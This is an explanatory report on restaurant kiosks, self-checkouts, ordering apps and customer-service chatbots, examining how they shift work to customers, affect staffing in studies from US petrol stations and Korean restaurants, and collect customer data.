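# Kiosks, ordering apps and chatbots: how they move work to customers, change staffing and collect data, and what deployers should disclose

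## What are these systems, and what are they accused of?

Self-service technology is any machine or program that lets customers complete a transaction without an employee doing it for them. Cash machines and self-service petrol pumps are familiar examples. Newer ones include restaurant touchscreens, tills where shoppers scan their own goods, ordering apps, and chatbots that answer customers in writing or speech. Businesses present these systems as conveniences, and many customers agree. Critics say they shift work from paid staff to customers, change how many people a business employs and on what terms, and collect far more about each customer than a cashier did. Some critics add that the word "convenience" keeps people from noticing these changes.

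### One order, placed three ways

A customer at a restaurant counter orders fries, a coffee and a cheeseburger without onions. The cashier finds the items on the till, enters "no onions", takes payment and deals with any problems, and the restaurant pays for that minute of work. The till records the items, the time and the means of payment. A bank card number may link this visit to her last one, but the restaurant probably doesn't know who she is unless she hands over a loyalty card.

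At a kiosk, a customer does the cashier's part herself. She looks through the menu screens, finds the button that removes onions, declines a larger drink, checks the list and pays. The restaurant may then have one fewer person at the front, or it may keep the same number of staff and move one to the kitchen or onto the floor to help customers who are stuck. The kiosk's software can log what she bought, which items she looked at and dropped, and how long she hesitated. If she types in a phone number to collect points, the whole record is linked to her.

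With the app, the customer's work starts before she arrives. She installs it on her own phone, opens an account, stores a card, picks the restaurant and confirms when she has arrived. The restaurant needs nobody to take the order, but staff still have to cook it and find her. The app also adds the most to the data collected about her. McDonald's' *Privacy Policy* for New Zealand allows the company, if the customer permits it on her phone, to collect the device's precise location while the app runs in the foreground or background. In Apple's App Store listing for the McDonald's USA app in April 2025, the developer declared that it may link purchases, financial information, location and search history to the user's identity. Both documents describe what a company may collect, which is not necessarily what it collects on every order. McDonald's (2026) covers restaurant visits, websites and apps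 in a single customer privacy statement.

### The systems, their history and their numbers

A kiosk is a touchscreen or voice terminal on the premises where customers order or pay. A self-checkout is a till where shoppers scan and pay for their own goods. An ordering app lets customers order or pay on their phones. A chatbot answers customers in writing, and a voice agent answers them aloud, over the telephone or through a drive-through speaker. The deployer is the business that uses any of these systems to serve customers, and the vendor is the company that built the system.

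Self-service predates electronic kiosks. The Automat, a coin-operated cafeteria, opened in the United States in 1902, and in 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly, a grocery where shoppers took goods from the shelves themselves. Until then, customers had usually given a clerk a list. Self-service petrol followed but met some resistance. New Jersey banned it in 1949 on safety grounds, and the bans there and in Oregon still stood in 2010. Economists have since used station records to estimate how much labour drivers supply at the pump. Cash machines spread from the 1970s, and large American retailers piloted self-checkout in the 1990s. IKEA had an online assistant called Anna by 2010, before the current chatbot boom. In the past few years, deployers have become able to put a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent replies, behind the chat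 window or the speaker. Customers can then ask in their own words instead of picking from a menu.

Kiosks are the easiest of these systems to count because they are physical units that have to be shipped. According to Datos Insights' *Hunger for Kiosks Grows as the Technology Extends Beyond Fast Food*, the number of self-ordering kiosks worldwide was approaching 450,000 by mid-2025, after a record year in which suppliers delivered more than 75,000. The United States has close to a third of them. McDonald's alone has over 143,000, according to the same firm's *Self-Ordering Kiosks*. At the redesigned shops of the bubble-tea chain Gong Cha, kiosks take 70% of transactions, and the chain says they have raised average spending by 10% to 15%. That increase in spending explains much of the enthusiasm for kiosks, whatever their effect on the wage bill.

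Self-checkout is even more common, but cashiers still handle most American grocery transactions. *Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report* (Markenson, 2026), from the food retailers' trade association, puts a third of grocery transactions at self-checkout lanes and about 60% at ordinary cashier lanes. The self-checkout share was already 30% in 2021, almost double that of 2018, as Fortune (2023) reported from an earlier FMI survey, so most of the increase came around the pandemic and the share has changed little since. The latest figure draws on 70 companies and eight sets of public accounts, which together represent over 42,000 stores in the United States and Canada, according to FMI (2026). It counts transactions, and since shoppers with small, easy baskets tend to choose self-checkout, the share of goods sold that way is probably lower. Worldwide, the number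 of machines is still growing. Datos Insights' *Global Self-Checkout Shipments Return to Historic Highs* reports nearly 220,000 deliveries in 2025, the second-highest total on record, and forecasts almost 2.3 million machines installed by 2031.

Voice ordering is at an earlier stage. Taco Bell uses it in more than 890 US restaurants across 38 states, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. McDonald's dropped a trial with IBM in 2024 after videos of botched orders spread online. It has since begun testing ArchIQ, a Google-powered system, at five US sites, according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026), and was still testing it in October, according to Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026). A franchise owner wrote that ArchIQ had so far handled 90% of its orders without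 an employee stepping in. Staff intervened in 22% of orders on 120 mystery-shopping visits to three other chains in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*. That article covers one vendor favourably, and the vendor's client scored best, so its ranking of the chains deserves more caution than the overall rate.

Ordering apps and chatbots have no shipping records, and the available figures measure their adoption only indirectly. FMI found that 80% of food retailers now sell online, up from roughly half before the pandemic. In *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*, Hong (2026) reports research by the advisory firm Metrigy in which about 22% of consumers preferred to deal with an AI agent, while businesses estimated the share at around 40%.

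### Three effects and a charge of concealment

The first claimed effect is work transfer, the movement of a task from a paid employee to an unpaid customer. Critics and enthusiasts describe it in similar terms. *Embracing the Self-Service Economy* (Castro, Atkinson and Ezell, 2010), a report for a technology think tank that favours self-service, distinguishes it from automation. A driver who pumps her own petrol has replaced the attendant, whereas an automatic car wash has replaced a crew. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025), based on interviews with 22 current and former cashiers, makes the same distinction more critically. It applies the term "pseudo-automation" to systems that look automatic but leave the task to customers or to other workers, who may be far away. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that about 1,000 people in India had reviewed some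 70% of the 2022 transactions in Amazon's cashierless "Just Walk Out" shops. Amazon denied it and said that the staff were labelling data to train the system.

The claim that these systems change staffing is separate from the claim that they move work to customers, and does not follow from it. According to Castro and colleagues, a retailer that has customers scan their own items may cut cashiers' hours or keep the hours and give cashiers other work. Workers often report cuts. "Cut our hours, cut our manpower," one cashier said in an interview reported in Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*. Working conditions can also change, since one employee may now watch several machines and mainly help customers who are having trouble.

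The remaining effect is data collection. It covers behavioural data, which records what people do, such as their taps, pauses, location and purchases, rather than what they state. A loyalty identifier (an account, phone number or card) links those records to one person across visits. The effects also influence one another. Levy and Barocas (2018) argue in *Refractive Surveillance* that shops use what they learn about customers to manage their workers, for instance in scheduling, and that replacing workers with self-service is one way this happens.

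In an interview in *The cost of convenience* (Ulrich, 2026), the management scholar Mathieu Lajante says the convenience of self-checkout can mask a trade in which customers supply free labour and data, while the gains seldom lead to lower prices for customers or higher wages for workers. The article also reports a claim by the UFCW, the union for many Canadian grocery workers, that some companies understaff their tills on purpose and tell employees to steer shoppers towards the machines. The union has an obvious interest in this claim, but if it is right, high use of self-checkout is poor evidence that shoppers like it.

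Concealment is the hardest part of the charge to pin down, because businesses discuss much of this openly. The chief executive of McDonald's wrote in a 2026 memo that as more of the customer's journey becomes automated, "there are fewer opportunities for guests to connect with crew." Harvard's Shift Project notes in *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* that vendors promote self-checkout to shops as a way to need fewer people at the till, and to shoppers as faster. Both pitches may be true. Whether it is covert to give each audience only one of them depends on what "covert" means, since lying, keeping a secret and not mentioning something are different.

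### Where the arguments come from

The phrase "shadow work" comes from the social critic Ivan Illich, who used it in *Shadow-Work* (1980) for the unpaid work that an industrial economy needs as a complement to wage labour, including housework, commuting and "the activities connected with shopping." People apply for wage labour, he wrote, but "into shadow-work you are put." The journalist Craig Lambert narrowed the phrase in his 2015 book *Shadow Work* to the sense most people now have in mind, which is unpaid tasks that people do on behalf of businesses and organisations, such as scanning groceries or booking their own flights.

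The term "work transfer" comes from the sociologist Nona Glazer. In *Women's Paid and Unpaid Labor*, Glazer (1993) used it for tasks in shops and health care that moved from paid women workers to women who did them unpaid, as shoppers and as relatives of the sick. Because the term describes a shift between two groups, it draws attention to who loses pay as well as who gains chores.

Marie-Anne Dujarier, a French sociologist, treats the customer's part as work in the full sense. In *The three sociological types of consumer work* she studies how suppliers prescribe and organise this work, what consumers actually do, and what it produces. She also reads marketing texts and finds in them a deliberate aim of putting consumers to work.

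The argument about jobs comes from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which a technology that takes over a task has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. It displaces the people who did the task, but it also raises productivity, which creates demand for workers in other tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they conclude that the threat comes less from brilliant machines than from "so-so technologies," such as automated customer service, which displace workers while saving little. This is most likely where wages were low and the machine is only slightly better than the workers. Self-checkout doesn't fit this idea neatly, because the customer takes over much of the task and the machine only part of it. The shop doesn't pay for the customer's time, so its accounts can show a gain in productivity even if the job takes longer than before.

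The idea of co-production runs counter to all of these. Writers on marketing and management have long pointed out that customers take part in most services (an accountant can't finish a tax return until the client hands over the figures), and some call them "partial employees." On this view, customers accept a larger role because they benefit from it. Castro and colleagues list the benefits as shorter waits, service at any hour, a choice of languages and not feeling rushed. In a 2009 survey they cite, 44% of respondents said they would prefer a hotel kiosk to avoid interacting with the clerk. Castro and colleagues also expect competition to make companies pass on savings through lower prices, and estimate that wider use of self-service would add about $130 billion a year to the US economy.

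Cova and Dalli (2009) object that this picture has consumers and producers living in harmony, when companies capture value that consumers create. The two sides disagree on two questions of fact, whether the savings reach customers and whether customers have a real choice. A real choice requires a staffed alternative, meaning a way to complete the same transaction with an employee, at the same price and without undue delay. Co-production is a fair description of self-service in a shop that keeps such an alternative, but if the shop has closed its staffed tills, customers' use of the machines is very weak evidence of what they want.

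### How researchers isolate a machine's effect

If a shop installs self-checkouts and its cashiers' hours then fall, the machines may be responsible, or business may have been slow everywhere. To address this, many staffing studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at places that adopted something with the change at places that did not.

Suppose Shop A installs the machines, and its cashiers' weekly hours fall from 200 to 170. Shop B, in a similar town, installs none, and its cashiers' weekly hours fall from 190 to 175. The method subtracts Shop B's change from Shop A's: (170 − 200) − (175 − 190) = −15. On this estimate, the machines removed 15 hours a week, and the other 15 would have gone regardless. Shop A's 30-hour drop is misleading on its own because hours were already falling, and the 5-hour gap between the shops afterwards is misleading because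 they started from different levels.

The subtraction depends on the assumption that, without the machines, Shop A's hours would have changed as Shop B's did. Researchers check this by looking at whether hours at the two shops rose and fell together in earlier years. They also use many shops, because with only two, a single resignation could produce the whole gap. The check can still miss some errors. A chain that can't find cashiers in one town may put its first machines there, and the machines will then seem to have caused a loss of hours that was about to happen anyway. Shoppers who dislike the machines may also switch to Shop B, which then needs more cashiers, making the loss at Shop A look larger than it was.

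## What work moves to the customer, and does the customer gain?

Someone has to enter each order or request, check it, handle the payment and fix whatever goes wrong. If the first attempt fails, someone also has to explain the problem again. Self-service moves most of these jobs to the customer, but which ones it moves varies by system.

| Job | Kiosk | Self-checkout | Ordering app | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
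| Entering the order or request | Finds each item and option in the menus | Scans each item, looks up loose produce, bags everything | Sets up an account first, then orders as at a kiosk | Describes the problem in words the program can handle |
| Checking it | Reads the list on the screen | Watches the prices come up | Reads the list and confirms the right branch | Judges whether the answer is correct |
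| Paying | Pays, picks a receipt, redeems coupons | Pays, redeems coupons | Keeps a stored card up to date | Usually nothing |
| Correcting errors | Goes back through the menus or finds an employee | Waits for an attendant to clear the machine | Cancels, or contacts the restaurant | Rephrases, then asks for a person |
| Explaining again | To whoever is at the counter | To the attendant | To restaurant staff or a support line | To a human agent, often from the beginning |

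Researchers tested the kiosks of three fast-food chains in Taiwan on 30 people who had never used one. They needed five tasks to cover a single order: choosing a meal, modifying it, changing the comment attached to it, paying and selecting a type of receipt, and redeeming an electronic coupon. A cashier does several of these without the customer noticing. According to *Usability Evaluation of Self-Ordering Kiosks in Fast Food Restaurants*, few customers used these kiosks, and queues at the counter remained.

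Chatbots most often add work by making customers explain their problem again. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) calls a handover a "cold transfer" if the customer has to start over with a human agent, and a "warm" one if the agent already knows what the customer told the chatbot. Customers prefer warm transfers, but chatbots typically can't provide them.

How much of this is extra work is open to argument. Castro and colleagues point out that a traveller at an airline desk has to wait while the agent types. At a kiosk she spends the same time or less, and only one person is working instead of two, so total labour falls by nearly half. They concede that some self-service systems are frustrating and waste people's time. Their argument works well for short, simple transactions, but they treat standing at a desk and operating a machine as the same thing. The argument is also weaker for a full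 trolley of groceries, which a practised cashier scans faster than most shoppers.

### The fourth attendant

The most reliable measurement of work moving to customers comes from petrol stations, where the product hardly varies and output is measured in gallons. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) uses the US Census of Retail Trade, which every five years recorded how many employees and pumps stations had and how many gallons they sold with and without an attendant. The data cover about a third of American stations in each census from 1977 to 1992. Over that period, the share of stations offering some self-service rose from 38% to 80%.

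Their model assumes fixed proportions. Filling a tank takes a car, a pump and a worker in the same place for the same few minutes, and a station can't make up for a missing worker with an extra pump. The gallons sold in one such interval are

G = γ × min(L/α, K, C)

where γ is the number of gallons per fill, L the attendants on duty, K the pumps, C the cars and α the number of attendants each car needs. Self-service changes only α. If drivers did everything, α would be zero, and if they did nothing it would equal the full-service figure. The amount of work that moved is therefore the gap between the two values of α.

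The census recorded each station's total employees, including any mechanics and shop cashiers, so Basker and colleagues estimated how employment rose with each extra gallon sold at full-service and at self-service pumps. They allowed for shops, repair bays, ownership and lasting differences between stations. They assumed that a fill took four minutes and 10.5 gallons and that an attendant worked 34 hours a week, so an attendant who always had a car waiting would pump 278,460 gallons a year. Their preferred estimates were that selling this much took about 1.58 attendants at full-service pumps and 1.22 at self-service pumps. At those rates, a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed about four attendants with full service and three with self-service, where customers did the work of the fourth.

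The figure of about a quarter fewer attendants is imprecise. Self-service pumps needed less labour in every version of the estimate, but the saving ranged from roughly a sixth to a half, depending on what the researchers controlled for. Their conclusion gives the saving as 0.4 workers per pump, but their own calculation gives 0.12. The 0.4 figure is approximately the labour that remains at a self-service pump.

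The study also found that self-service inflates measured productivity, which economists usually calculate as output per employee. With four attendants, the station in the example sells 175,000 gallons per attendant, and with three it sells 233,000. Output per employee rises by a third, though nobody fills a tank any faster, because the measure leaves out the driver's labour. To correct for this, Basker and colleagues marked down self-service gallons by 23% and compared the result with the ordinary measure. The two were 7.5% apart in 1977 and 20% apart in 1992, so the shift to self-service had inflated measured productivity by about 12.5%.

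Some of the gain was real, though, because self-service stations don't have to pay attendants for the time between cars. They sold about 151,000 gallons per pump each year, compared with about 105,000 at full-service stations. The difference fits that explanation, but busy stations may also have been quicker to convert.

### What the driver earned

Basker and colleagues estimate that full service cost about 11 cents more per gallon than self-service in 1982, in 1992 dollars. They don't calculate an hourly wage for drivers who pumped their own petrol, but their figures allow a rough estimate. On 10.5 gallons, a driver saved roughly $1.16 for at most four minutes' work, or about $17 an hour. Petrol-station workers earned around $270 for a 34-hour week, or about $8 an hour. By this estimate, the driver's saving was about twice the attendant's hourly wage, and it was untaxed.

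The driver waits at the pump either way, so self-service takes little or no extra time from her. The $1.16 compensates her for getting out of the car, holding the nozzle and losing the oil and tyre checks an attendant might have done. On that view, self-service was an even better deal than $17 an hour suggests.

A second correction is needed because part of the full-service premium was price discrimination, meaning that stations charged more to drivers who were willing to pay more. Converting a typical pump to self-service would have saved a station about $1,680 a year in wages but given up between $5,740 and $10,740 in premiums. The wage saving comes to about 19 cents per fill, against a price gap of $1.16. Most of the gap therefore reflects a high price for drivers who stayed in their cars, rather than a fall in the self-service price below what everyone used to pay. A driver's true saving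 may have been much nearer 19 cents.

Kim, in *Changing Market Structure and Evolving Ways to Compete*, followed Korean petrol stations from 2010, when self-service was very rare, to 2015, when it had a quarter of the market. Self-service stations charged about 5% less and pushed down the prices of rivals nearby. Over the same years, the stations that kept attendants added other services and raised their prices, so the gap widened. Competition led stations to pass savings on to people who could pump their own petrol, while people who wanted or needed an attendant paid more.

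Soetevent and Bružikas (2017), in *The Impact of Process Innovation on Prices*, studied the removal of cashiers from petrol stations in the Netherlands, where drivers already filled their own tanks. They applied difference-in-differences to 2,973 stations between 2005 and 2011. Prices at stations that became unmanned fell by 1.0% to 2.1% in the week of the change and stayed down, saving drivers between 60 cents and €1.24 on a 40-litre tank. They found no significant effect on neighbouring stations.

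Petrol is an unusually favourable case for customers who serve themselves. The price is on a sign by the road, the product is nearly the same everywhere, and a station with both self-service and full-service pumps has to post two prices. A restaurant kiosk normally charges the counter price. Competition may still force the restaurant to lower its prices in general, but customers who order at the counter get that reduction too, so it doesn't reward kiosk use. Without a discount, any gain from using the kiosk has to come from saving time or from the experience of ordering itself.

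### Short queues and long ones

A simple sum shows when time alone makes the work worthwhile:

net gain = time saved waiting − time spent working + any price cut

"Waiting" here includes standing at the counter while a cashier takes the order. A price cut counts as the number of minutes the customer would give up to save that much money.

In *Examining Self-Service Kiosks in Quick-Service Restaurant Settings*, Torres (2019) randomly assigned customers at a university Burger King to a kiosk or a cashier and timed 192 of them from the first tap or word to the receipt. Orders took 48.9 seconds on average at the kiosk and 58.7 with a cashier. The whole difference came from quiet periods, when kiosk orders took 43 seconds and cashier orders 63. At busy times both took about 55 seconds. Torres didn't measure how long people queued, so the long queue below, with four people ahead at a single cashier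 and a kiosk free, is an assumption. The slower customer, who needs three minutes at the screen, is also an assumption.

| Customer and queue | Counter | Kiosk | Net gain from the kiosk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average customer, nobody ahead | 1 min 3 s | 43 s | about +20 s |
| Average customer, four ahead at the counter | 4 min 34 s | 55 s | +3 min 39 s |
| Slower customer, nobody ahead | 1 min 3 s | 3 min | −1 min 57 s |
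| Slower customer, four ahead at the counter | 4 min 34 s | 3 min | +1 min 34 s |

Most of the benefit comes from skipping the queue, and very little from the machine being quicker than a cashier. A discount could make up for the one case in which the customer loses time. If that slower customer values her time at $15 an hour, 50 cents off the meal would offset the two minutes she loses.

This calculation can overstate the customer's gain. Kiosks can take orders faster than a kitchen can cook them, in which case the customer waits after ordering instead of before. The result also depends on how long the counter queue is now. If a restaurant removes a cashier, the counter queue grows and so does the kiosk's calculated advantage, even though no customer is better off than before. A customer who waited one minute last year and now spends one minute working at a screen has gained nothing.

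### The same sum for a chatbot

A chatbot may also fail to resolve the customer's request. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with a chatbot or a human agent. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with an agent. But chatbots had resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while agents had resolved 79% to 87%. Average satisfaction was 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for agents. People were relying on memory, and the two groups may have had different problems, so these figures don't prove that agents would have resolved the requests that chatbots didn't.

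Suppose a chatbot takes three minutes and succeeds 40% of the time, while reaching and talking to an agent takes ten minutes. A customer who tries the chatbot first spends three minutes on it and, 60% of the time, ten more on the agent. That averages nine minutes, one less than going straight to the agent. If the agent takes only five minutes, the chatbot route averages six, so the customer loses a minute. A warm transfer, in which the agent receives what the customer told the chatbot, helps in both cases because the customer doesn't have to repeat it.

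Kagan and colleagues then tested whether people choose the option with the shortest expected time. In online experiments with real waiting and a cash reward, participants chose between a queue that always led to a solution and an instant first stage that might fail and send them to a queue. They chose the instant stage more often as that option improved, but far less often than if they had been minimising expected time. This held even when nothing on the screen mentioned a chatbot. Participants disliked the uncertainty and, separately, going through two stages. Telling them that one option was a bot made them more reluctant to choose it only when the waits were long.

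Customers therefore resist chatbots partly because the process may waste their effort, and a deployer can change that process. In the experiments, showing average waiting times increased chatbot use, and so did being candid about when the chatbot couldn't help, at least when waits were short.

### Effort, control and having no choice

Customers can gain more than time from a kiosk. Castro and colleagues say that customers at a machine control the encounter and don't feel rushed. In Torres's study, kiosk users rated their willingness to use the same method again at 6.2 out of 7, against 5.1 among those who went to the cashier, and they were also more satisfied. But only 9 of the 192 customers were 30 or older, and the study took place in a student union, where people are probably more comfortable with touchscreens than customers elsewhere.

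Self-ordering can also improve accuracy, because staff can't mishear the order and the customer can read it before paying. But if she presses the wrong button, the mistake is hers, and she has to find someone to fix it.

Whether a customer feels rushed at a kiosk depends on who is standing behind her. *Lined Up?* (Lee and Lu, 2023) studied people ordering on a screen as a line formed. Participants felt more stress and ordered less food, according to Temple University (2024), where the two researchers worked. The study used a website that imitated a restaurant's ordering screen, so a real lunchtime crowd might have a stronger or weaker effect. Kiosks save the most time when queues are long, which is also when they are most stressful to use.

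Supermarket shoppers seem to notice the work that self-checkout moves to them. Nusrat and Huang (2024), in *Feeling rewarded and entitled to be served*, found that regular checkouts produced more store loyalty than self-checkouts. Customers felt that the cashier had saved them effort and that they were entitled to that service. Several of the five studies asked people to imagine a shopping trip (Drexel University, *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?*), and people may overrate an imagined chore that they barely notice while shopping.

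Cook, Fitzgerald and Sadeghein (2021), in *Consumer effort in service encounters*, found in two experiments using imagined scenarios that the same task seemed like less effort when people could choose between a machine and a person. People valued a service less as it seemed to demand more effort, including emotional effort such as keeping up a pleasant face. Hilton, Hughes and colleagues (2013), in *Adopting self-service technology to do more with less*, drew on 24 interviews with consumers aged 18 to over 65. They argue that a company that makes customers into partial employees should ensure that customers feel they get back at least as much as they put in.

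### People for whom the machine is harder

Some customers spend so long on the work that they gain nothing, and others cannot do it at all. Nam, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Elderly Users' Emotional and Behavioral Responses to Self-Service Technology in Fast-Food Restaurants*, surveyed older people in Korea who had used self-service in restaurants. Negative feelings were associated with time pressure and with how easy or hard the system seemed, but had no significant link to crowding or to the users' physical condition. A confusing menu that makes customers feel rushed may therefore do more harm than a crowded restaurant.

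Better design can remove part of the burden. *Enhancing the Usability of Self-service Kiosks for Older Adults* (2021) reports an experiment in which younger and older people ordered from a menu at eight versions of a kiosk, with and without partitions and a chair. The older participants' performance varied much more between versions than the younger participants' did, and sitting down reduced the time older participants needed and the workload they reported. A chair is cheap, but a restaurant that wants customers to move along quickly has a reason not to offer one.

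Jang and Kim (2026) interviewed 12 employees of Korean restaurant chains for *How employees of Korean franchise restaurants perceive older adult kiosk accessibility*. The employees saw making kiosks easier to use as a business opportunity, but also as an operational burden that competed with profit. Jang and Kim cite a survey in which 71.7% of franchise owners gave lower labour costs as their main reason for installing kiosks. Owners with that motive may still serve older customers well, but the saving shrinks each time an employee has to help.

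Disabled customers can gain or lose a great deal. Castro and colleagues note that online shopping can be easier than going to a shop for people with limited mobility. But a blind customer can't feel buttons on a flat touchscreen, and a customer in a wheelchair may be unable to reach a screen mounted for someone standing. Soetevent and Bružikas report that four Spanish regions began requiring an employee at every petrol station during opening hours after employers, unions and consumer groups raised concerns about barriers to disabled people, safety and jobs.

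Castro and colleagues respond to complaints about lost choice by saying that most people who make them don't want to pay extra for personal service. That may be a fair response to people who would rather not use the machine, but those who can't use it have to pay the higher price to be served at all. The Korean drivers who depended on attendants were in that position as the premium rose.

### What people say they prefer

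Surveys seem to disagree about whether customers want these systems, and some of the most favourable come from companies that sell them. Pizza Marketplace's *3 in 4 diners open to restaurant AI, PAR survey finds* (2026) reports that discomfort with AI in restaurants fell from 41% to 27% in a year, based on a June 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults by PAR, which sells software to restaurants. Tillster, another software provider, found that 57% of customers wished restaurants had more kiosks, up from 36% the year before, according to Restaurant Business. Intouch Insight, a mystery-shopping firm that sells to restaurant chains, reports that 76% of guests thought the screen was the smarter choice when lines were long.

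Advisory firms, which sell research to the same businesses but not the machines, report less enthusiasm among customers. Hong reports that only about a fifth of the consumers in Metrigy's research preferred an AI agent, although that share grew by more than four percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that 87% considered access to a human agent essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

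The surveys disagree in large part because they used different questions. A person can prefer a human cashier and still not mind a machine, so PAR's result and Metrigy's can both be right. Intouch Insight asked about long lines, where the kiosk does best in the calculation above. Even in PAR's survey, 47% said AI goes too far if it replaces most human interaction, and 44% said it does if they can't easily reach a person. PAR has an interest in a more favorable answer, so those two figures are probably the most trustworthy in its survey.

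Stated preferences also predict behaviour poorly. In Gartner's survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service. Some of the gap may be people who never had the option, but Gartner attributes it largely to past experience of chatbots that misunderstood the problem or made it harder to reach a person.

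### Handing the work to an agent

Customers may soon be able to hand this work to a personal AI agent, a program that acts for its user. An agent that can place orders could find the items, apply the coupon and fill in the payment details. The customer would only have to say what she wants, approve the price and check the result. In Gartner's survey, customers were already about three times as likely to have used an outside generative AI tool as the company's own chatbot in their latest service contact. In PAR's survey, 62% said they would order through a large language model "given the right offer".

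The agent cuts the customer's work to a few seconds, though any subscription fee reduces the gain. It would help least with a short kiosk order, where there is little time to save, and most with long jobs, such as a weekly grocery order or a complaint that has to be explained to three departments. Mistakes would be harder to fix, because the customer would first have to find out whether the agent or the restaurant got the order wrong.

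When a software agent places the order, the work that moved from the employee to the customer moves again, to a program the customer may be paying for, and doesn't return to the restaurant's payroll. Restaurants have reasons to resist or encourage this. PAR's chief executive urges them to move quickly and "own that relationship" before someone else does, and one way to do that would be to offer a discount on orders placed by an agent. Customers who struggle with touchscreens could gain the most, since they could speak an order to a phone they have already set up to suit them, provided the restaurant accepts orders from outside its own app.

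## Do kiosks, self-checkouts and apps reduce staff?

Suppose a restaurant has four people at the counter, each working 30 hours a week, and installs a kiosk that takes over 20 of those 120 hours. The owner could dismiss one person and give the other three about 33 hours each. She could keep all four but cut them to 25 hours each, reducing their pay by a sixth. She could replace a permanent employee with a temporary one whose shifts are easier to cancel in a quiet week. Or she could keep everyone's hours the same and have them serve more customers.

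"Staffing" can mean headcount, hours, the mix of permanent and temporary jobs, pay, or the intensity of the work. A chain that keeps every employee but cuts everyone's hours can truthfully say that its kiosks eliminated no jobs. Most researchers have measured only one or two of these, which explains some of their disagreement.

### Korean restaurants

Korea has unusually good data on restaurants because the Korea Rural Economic Institute interviews about 3,000 of them every year about both their technology and their staff. In 2018, 0.9% used unmanned ordering. The share rose to 7.8% in 2023 (Asia Business Daily, *"Labor Costs Are Frightening"... Food Service Companies Rapidly Adopt Unmanned Ordering Machines*) and 12.9% in 2024 (Asia Business Daily, *Delivery App Fees Exceed 300,000 Won a Month*, 2025). About two thirds of these systems are kiosks and 28% run on customers' own phones, so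 the results probably apply in part to ordering apps.

*Technology adoption and jobs* (Yoon, 2023) uses the survey's results for 2018 to 2021, which cover 12,224 restaurants, 448 of them with a kiosk. The institute interviews a new sample each year, so Yoon couldn't compare the same restaurant before and after it bought a kiosk. Instead, Yoon compared restaurants with and without kiosks in the same area, year and type of cuisine, and adjusted for sales, profits, customer numbers and other equipment.

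Restaurants with kiosks had no fewer full-time or part-time employees than those without. However, the main estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large reduction in full-time staff. It puts the difference at 0.9 more full-time workers, with a margin of error from about 1.6 fewer to 3.5 more, and the average restaurant in the sample had only 1.5 full-time workers. A second estimate, which uses logarithms and gives less weight to the largest restaurants, is more precise and also shows no reduction.

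Yoon did find that part-time workers at restaurants with kiosks earned 14.7% less a month, a gap of about 164,000 won (roughly $148). Yoon takes this as support for the theory that new technology raises the value of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. But monthly pay also depends on how many shifts a person works. When Yoon narrowed the comparison to 848 closely matched restaurants, part-timers at those with kiosks earned about a fifth less and worked nearly a fifth fewer days. The gap in days is not statistically significant, because only 222 of those restaurants had part-timers to compare. If the gap is real, it accounts for most of the difference in pay, and the finding would be more about hours than wages.

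The other clear result is that restaurants with kiosks had 0.125 fewer unpaid family workers, against an average of 0.4. These relatives typically work more than nine hours a day, 26 days a month. Where a kiosk replaced one of them, the work moved from an unpaid relative to customers, who are also unpaid. Yoon traces the results mainly to franchises. Independent restaurants with kiosks paid their full-time staff more.

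In July 2024 the Korea Employment Information Service published a gloomier estimate, from a separate survey of about 2,000 restaurants and pubs. The 605 that had introduced kiosks lost an average of 0.21 sales and serving workers each, or 11.5%, according to QSR Media's *Digital kiosks in South Korea reduce restaurant staff by 11.5%*. Temporary and daily jobs fell by 0.159 per restaurant, while permanent jobs rose by 0.09. Tablets at the table reduced serving staff by 7.5% at 110 restaurants, and serving robots had no significant effect.

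The remaining staff at restaurants with kiosks each worked about two hours more a week, so paid hours fell by less than headcount. If the workers who left had worked 30 hours a week, as was typical of part-timers in Yoon's data, a cut of 0.21 workers from a base of about 1.8 removed roughly six hours a week. Two extra hours for each of the remaining 1.6 workers restored about three. By this rough calculation, about half of the lost hours went to the remaining staff, and total serving hours fell by 5% or 6%.

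The Korea Rural Economic Institute's own analysis of its survey, also from 2024, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about which workers lost out. Restaurants with unmanned ordering had 0.054 fewer regular employees and 0.114 more non-regular ones, according to Asia Business Daily, and their sales were 8.9% higher. In the institute's account, the machines reduce the need for regular staff, and owners then hire casual staff to serve the additional customers. It thinks owners choose between the two by cost and flexibility, regardless of which tasks the machine took over, because regular and non-regular restaurant employees do much the same work.

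Im's Korea Labor Institute analysis (임, 2025), *음식점 및 주점업 노동시장 현황과 특징* ("The State and Features of the Restaurant and Bar Labour Market"), used the same annual survey up to 2023. At a given level of sales, restaurants with unmanned ordering had 0.57 fewer workers than those without it over the whole period and 0.27 fewer in 2023. Restaurants that used delivery apps had slightly more staff than others during the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022, but 0.27 fewer workers in 2023.

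### Why the Korean figures disagree

The findings differ partly because the studies count staff differently. Yoon divided employees into full-time and part-time, while the Rural Economic Institute divided them into regular and non-regular. If an owner replaces a regular employee with a non-regular one who works the same full-time hours, the institute's figures change but Yoon's probably don't. The Employment Information Service's 11.5% figure covers only sales and serving staff, so a waiter who moves to the kitchen counts as a loss in that figure but as no change in Yoon's.

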